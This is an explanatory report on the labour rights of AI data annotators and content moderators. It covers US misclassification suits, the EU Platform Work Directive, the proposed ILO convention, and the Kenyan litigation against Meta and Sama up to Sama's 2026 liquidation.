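In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform, sued Scale, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid him. Another former Outlier worker filed a similar case in January 2025. Six more people sued that month over psychological harm they attributed to the material they had to handle. In May 2025 a worker sued Surge AI, alleging that it misclassified its annotators and did not pay them for training. Workers have also brought misclassification claims against Mercor and Handshake.

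In its defence, Scale says it follows the law, pays fairly and offers flexible work. Flexible hours help a company meet point A of the ABC test, but not point B.

The US Labor Department also investigated whether Scale complied with federal law on pay and worker classification, but TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that it had dropped the inquiry. That is not a ruling that Scale obeyed the law, and workers can still bring their own cases. The federal classification test is less favourable to them than California's, because courts weigh several signs of whether a worker depends on the company or is in business for themselves.

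Many platform contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. The contractor in the example would be owed about $2,900 after six months, which is too little to interest most lawyers. A class action for 1,000 people in her position would be worth about $2.9 million, so whether workers must arbitrate individually can matter as much as whether they are legally employees.

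### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls and directs the work. The platform can then try to prove otherwise. Each country judges control by its own law and practice, taking EU case law into account, so the same job could count as employment in one country but not in another.

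Some of the protections also cover people who are genuinely self-employed. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform has to give written reasons. If Alejandra, the Peruvian worker who still had no explanation four months after losing her Appen account, had been working in the EU, these rules would have given her a right to one.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

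The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, decided in June 2025 that its standard on platform work should include a binding convention, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one could not bind any country before mid-2027.

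| Rule | Data workers it can help | Data workers it leaves out | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's ABC test | People in California whom a vendor treats as contractors | People elsewhere; some licensed professionals | In force |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People working in the EU through a platform based anywhere | People outside the EU, even if the client is European | National laws due by 2 December |
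| ILO convention on platform work | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Platform workers in other countries | Not yet binding on any country |
| Kenya's Employment Act | Employees, such as Sama's office staff | Freelancers, unless a court finds they are employees | In force; Meta's responsibility for Sama's staff undecided |

### Daniel Motaung's case against Meta and Sama

The two main Kenyan cases concern content moderation. Sama's moderators reviewed Facebook posts and removed those that broke the platform's rules. Other Sama teams labelled passages for OpenAI's language model work or data for Meta's AI products. Those annotators did not bring these cases, but a ruling on a client's responsibility for outsourced staff could also help them.

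Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Sama and two Meta companies in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting, according to Nothias (2026), an overview of the litigation. A month later, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop him speaking to the press.

Sama argued that it had dismissed Motaung lawfully and that he couldn't sue on behalf of people he hadn't named. Meta argued that its companies were American and Irish, did no business in Kenya and were not subject to its constitution. It also pointed out that Sama accepted full responsibility as Motaung's employer. These arguments appear in the appeal judgment, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024).

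In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case, although Motaung had not obtained permission to serve court papers abroad. He got that permission in January 2024, about 20 months after he sued.

### The moderators' case

In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it in Nairobi, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. More than 180 moderators eventually joined a second lawsuit, filed that March. They called the redundancies a sham and alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire people from Sama.

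In June 2023 a judge found that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, according to DW's *Kenya*, and ordered it to ensure that they had medical, psychiatric and psychological care. Meta agreed to mediation in August, but the talks failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempts to be removed from both cases. Mutemi had cited an earlier Kenyan ruling that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work can't avoid liability when the worker is harmed. Meta had cited another, that the labour court can't hear a dispute unless there is an employment relationship. The judges held, without choosing between these positions, that whether Meta employed the moderators and whether it did business in Kenya were questions of fact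 that needed evidence and a full trial.

In a less publicised decision in Meta's favour, the court also set aside the June 2023 orders because the judge had in effect decided the moderators' final rights before a trial (The Citizen, *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*). It also lifted orders that had stopped Sama making the moderators redundant (Muthoni, 2024, *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*). The moderators therefore kept their right to a trial but lost their interim protection. The finding that Meta was their principal employer is no longer a safe precedent for other data workers.

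Meta and Sama then went to the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to pause the moderators' case in the meantime, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court allows Facebook moderators’ case against Meta to proceed*. Rulings due on 12 February 2026 were postponed without a new date, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's notice *Kenya* (2026).

On 22 April 2026 the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination. Her written evidence was that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing the moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators dispute both points, which bear on how much control Meta had. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, and the parties were waiting for a hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

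### The end of Meta's contract and of Sama

Six days before that order, Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Most of them worked on the programme Meta had cancelled, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* reports that Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta but still labelled data for it. Most of the people laid off in 2026 were therefore probably data workers, while those suing were former moderators.

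When a company leaves Kenya, employees who lose their jobs are legally entitled to notice and to severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service. Freelancers whose platform leaves have no such right unless a court treats them as employees.

In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). No court had yet decided at trial whether the moderators' claims were true.

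### What the liquidation means for the claimants

The moderators want a year's salary each for unfair dismissal, plus 10 million shillings for unfair labour practices and 20 million for violations of their rights. Leaving out the salaries, 187 claimants would receive:

187 × 30 million = 5.61 billion shillings, or about $43 million at 130 shillings to the dollar

AP puts the moderators' claim at $1.6 billion, far more than these sums add up to. That figure may come from a different case, which concerns Facebook's algorithms and isn't a labour dispute. Nothias reports that victims of hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war want Meta to create a fund of 1.6 billion.

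When a company is insolvent, ordinary creditors share whatever remains after secured and priority debts are paid. Suppose the claimants win 5.6 billion shillings, and Sama owes other ordinary creditors 1.4 billion and has 350 million left to divide among them all. Each creditor would get 5% of its claim, so a moderator owed 30 million would receive 1.5 million.

If the court also holds Meta liable for the full amount, the claimants can collect the rest from Meta. Whether they get any substantial compensation could therefore depend on whether Meta was responsible for them. Proving Meta's responsibility may also become harder. The April order required Sama's witnesses to appear for cross-examination, but a company in liquidation may have few staff left to find witnesses and records.

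In a newer case, thirty other former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, from Meta and Sama, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns on technology and human rights, responded to the closure by calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the client benefits (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

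Kenya's government has been more concerned with attracting outsourcing companies. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. A 2024 Senate bill proposed making the outsourcing firm, not its client, answerable for workers' claims. Under such a rule, the moderators could have sued only Sama.

### Unions and workers' associations

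Lawsuits take years, and workers have also organised to improve conditions. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. The union brought together moderators and people who had labelled text for a language model, because both groups had similar complaints about disturbing material and poor support.

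The Data Labelers Association focuses on annotation. Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography before becoming the association's secretary general, is campaigning for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, a recruitment meeting in a Nairobi park, according to Koebler.

The clearest reported gain came in the United States in January 2023, when the contractor RaterLabs raised the wages of people who rate Google's search results from as little as $10 an hour to between $14 and $14.50. The Alphabet Workers Union, which admits contractors' staff as well as Google's own employees, had campaigned for higher pay. For someone working 29 hours a week, a rise from $10 to $14 adds about $6,000 a year. The union may not deserve credit for all of it, because American wages were rising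 quickly at the time and there was no comparison group.

American law protects employees who form a union but not independent contractors, who may also break competition law if they agree among themselves on a minimum price. Confidentiality agreements also make organising risky. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want companies to let workers organise without fear of breaching them.

### Standards that buyers set

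A developer can also require its vendors to treat workers better. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include AI developers, publishes guidance for companies that buy data work. The guidance recommends paying at least a living wage and testing tasks first to see how long they take. Anthropic's $16 minimum for people who label its data is a similar but simpler standard.

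Such a standard has to specify what the worker receives, because little of the hourly price OpenAI paid Sama reached the annotators. It also has to count unpaid time, such as waiting for tasks.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid setting detailed standards for suppliers, because the more a client dictates pay and conditions, the stronger the argument that it is a joint employer. Google used to require its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. It dropped the rule in 2024, saying that this would help it avoid having to bargain with suppliers' unions. A law that made clients responsible whether or not they set standards would remove this reason to avoid setting them.

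Appen made changes at its Philippine office during Fairwork's assessment. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny can change a vendor's procedures, but weaker evidence that it can change the terms that cost a vendor most, such as permanent contracts.

### Do stricter rules drive the work elsewhere?

Opponents of stricter rules argue that annotation can move to another country within weeks, so workers who gain better rights lose their jobs. Events in Kenya seem to support this. Its courts let workers sue a foreign client, Remotasks left in March 2024, and Sama lost Meta's contract and closed. Meta's moderation work moved too. The Guardian reported in April 2025 that Majorel was doing it in Ghana, where workers were preparing their own lawsuits.

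The timing of the other departures fits less well with lawsuits as the cause. Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan in the same month, so a Kenyan lawsuit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Meta kept buying data labelling from Sama in Nairobi for almost four years after Motaung sued, and ended the contract only after the allegations about private footage from its smart glasses. According to HapaKenya (2026), Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March 2026, about two weeks before the layoffs, that it was investigating those allegations.

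Meta reportedly gave a third reason, that Sama no longer met its standards (Blogshop's *1,100 Kenyan Workers Face Layoffs As Meta Ends Deal With Sama*, an unattributed repost). Sama's statement that lawsuits caused its liquidation deserves some weight, since legal costs and bad publicity can ruin a company. But Sama had an interest in blaming the people suing it, and it had just lost a contract that supported much of its Nairobi office.

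Kenya is also a poor test of stricter rules, because the moderators relied on a constitution and an employment law that were more than a decade old. At most, the case shows what happened when workers tried to enforce existing rights. To measure the effect on jobs, a researcher would need to compare the amount of data work in Kenya before and after the lawsuits, and compare that change with similar countries that had no such lawsuits. The closure of one company is not enough evidence, since its clients may have hired another firm in the same city.

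The objection is strongest for simple tasks that people in many countries can do. Even for those tasks, wages are only part of the price, so OpenAI's bill might not have come close to doubling if Sama had doubled its annotators' pay. A developer might accept a modest increase to keep a trained team, or it might move the work elsewhere to save money.

Labour laws in California and the EU protect people who work there, so a vendor can avoid the cost of complying by sending tasks elsewhere. If a developer's home country made it responsible for data workers wherever they live, moving the work from Nairobi to Accra would not change its obligations to them, though it could still replace the workers with a model.
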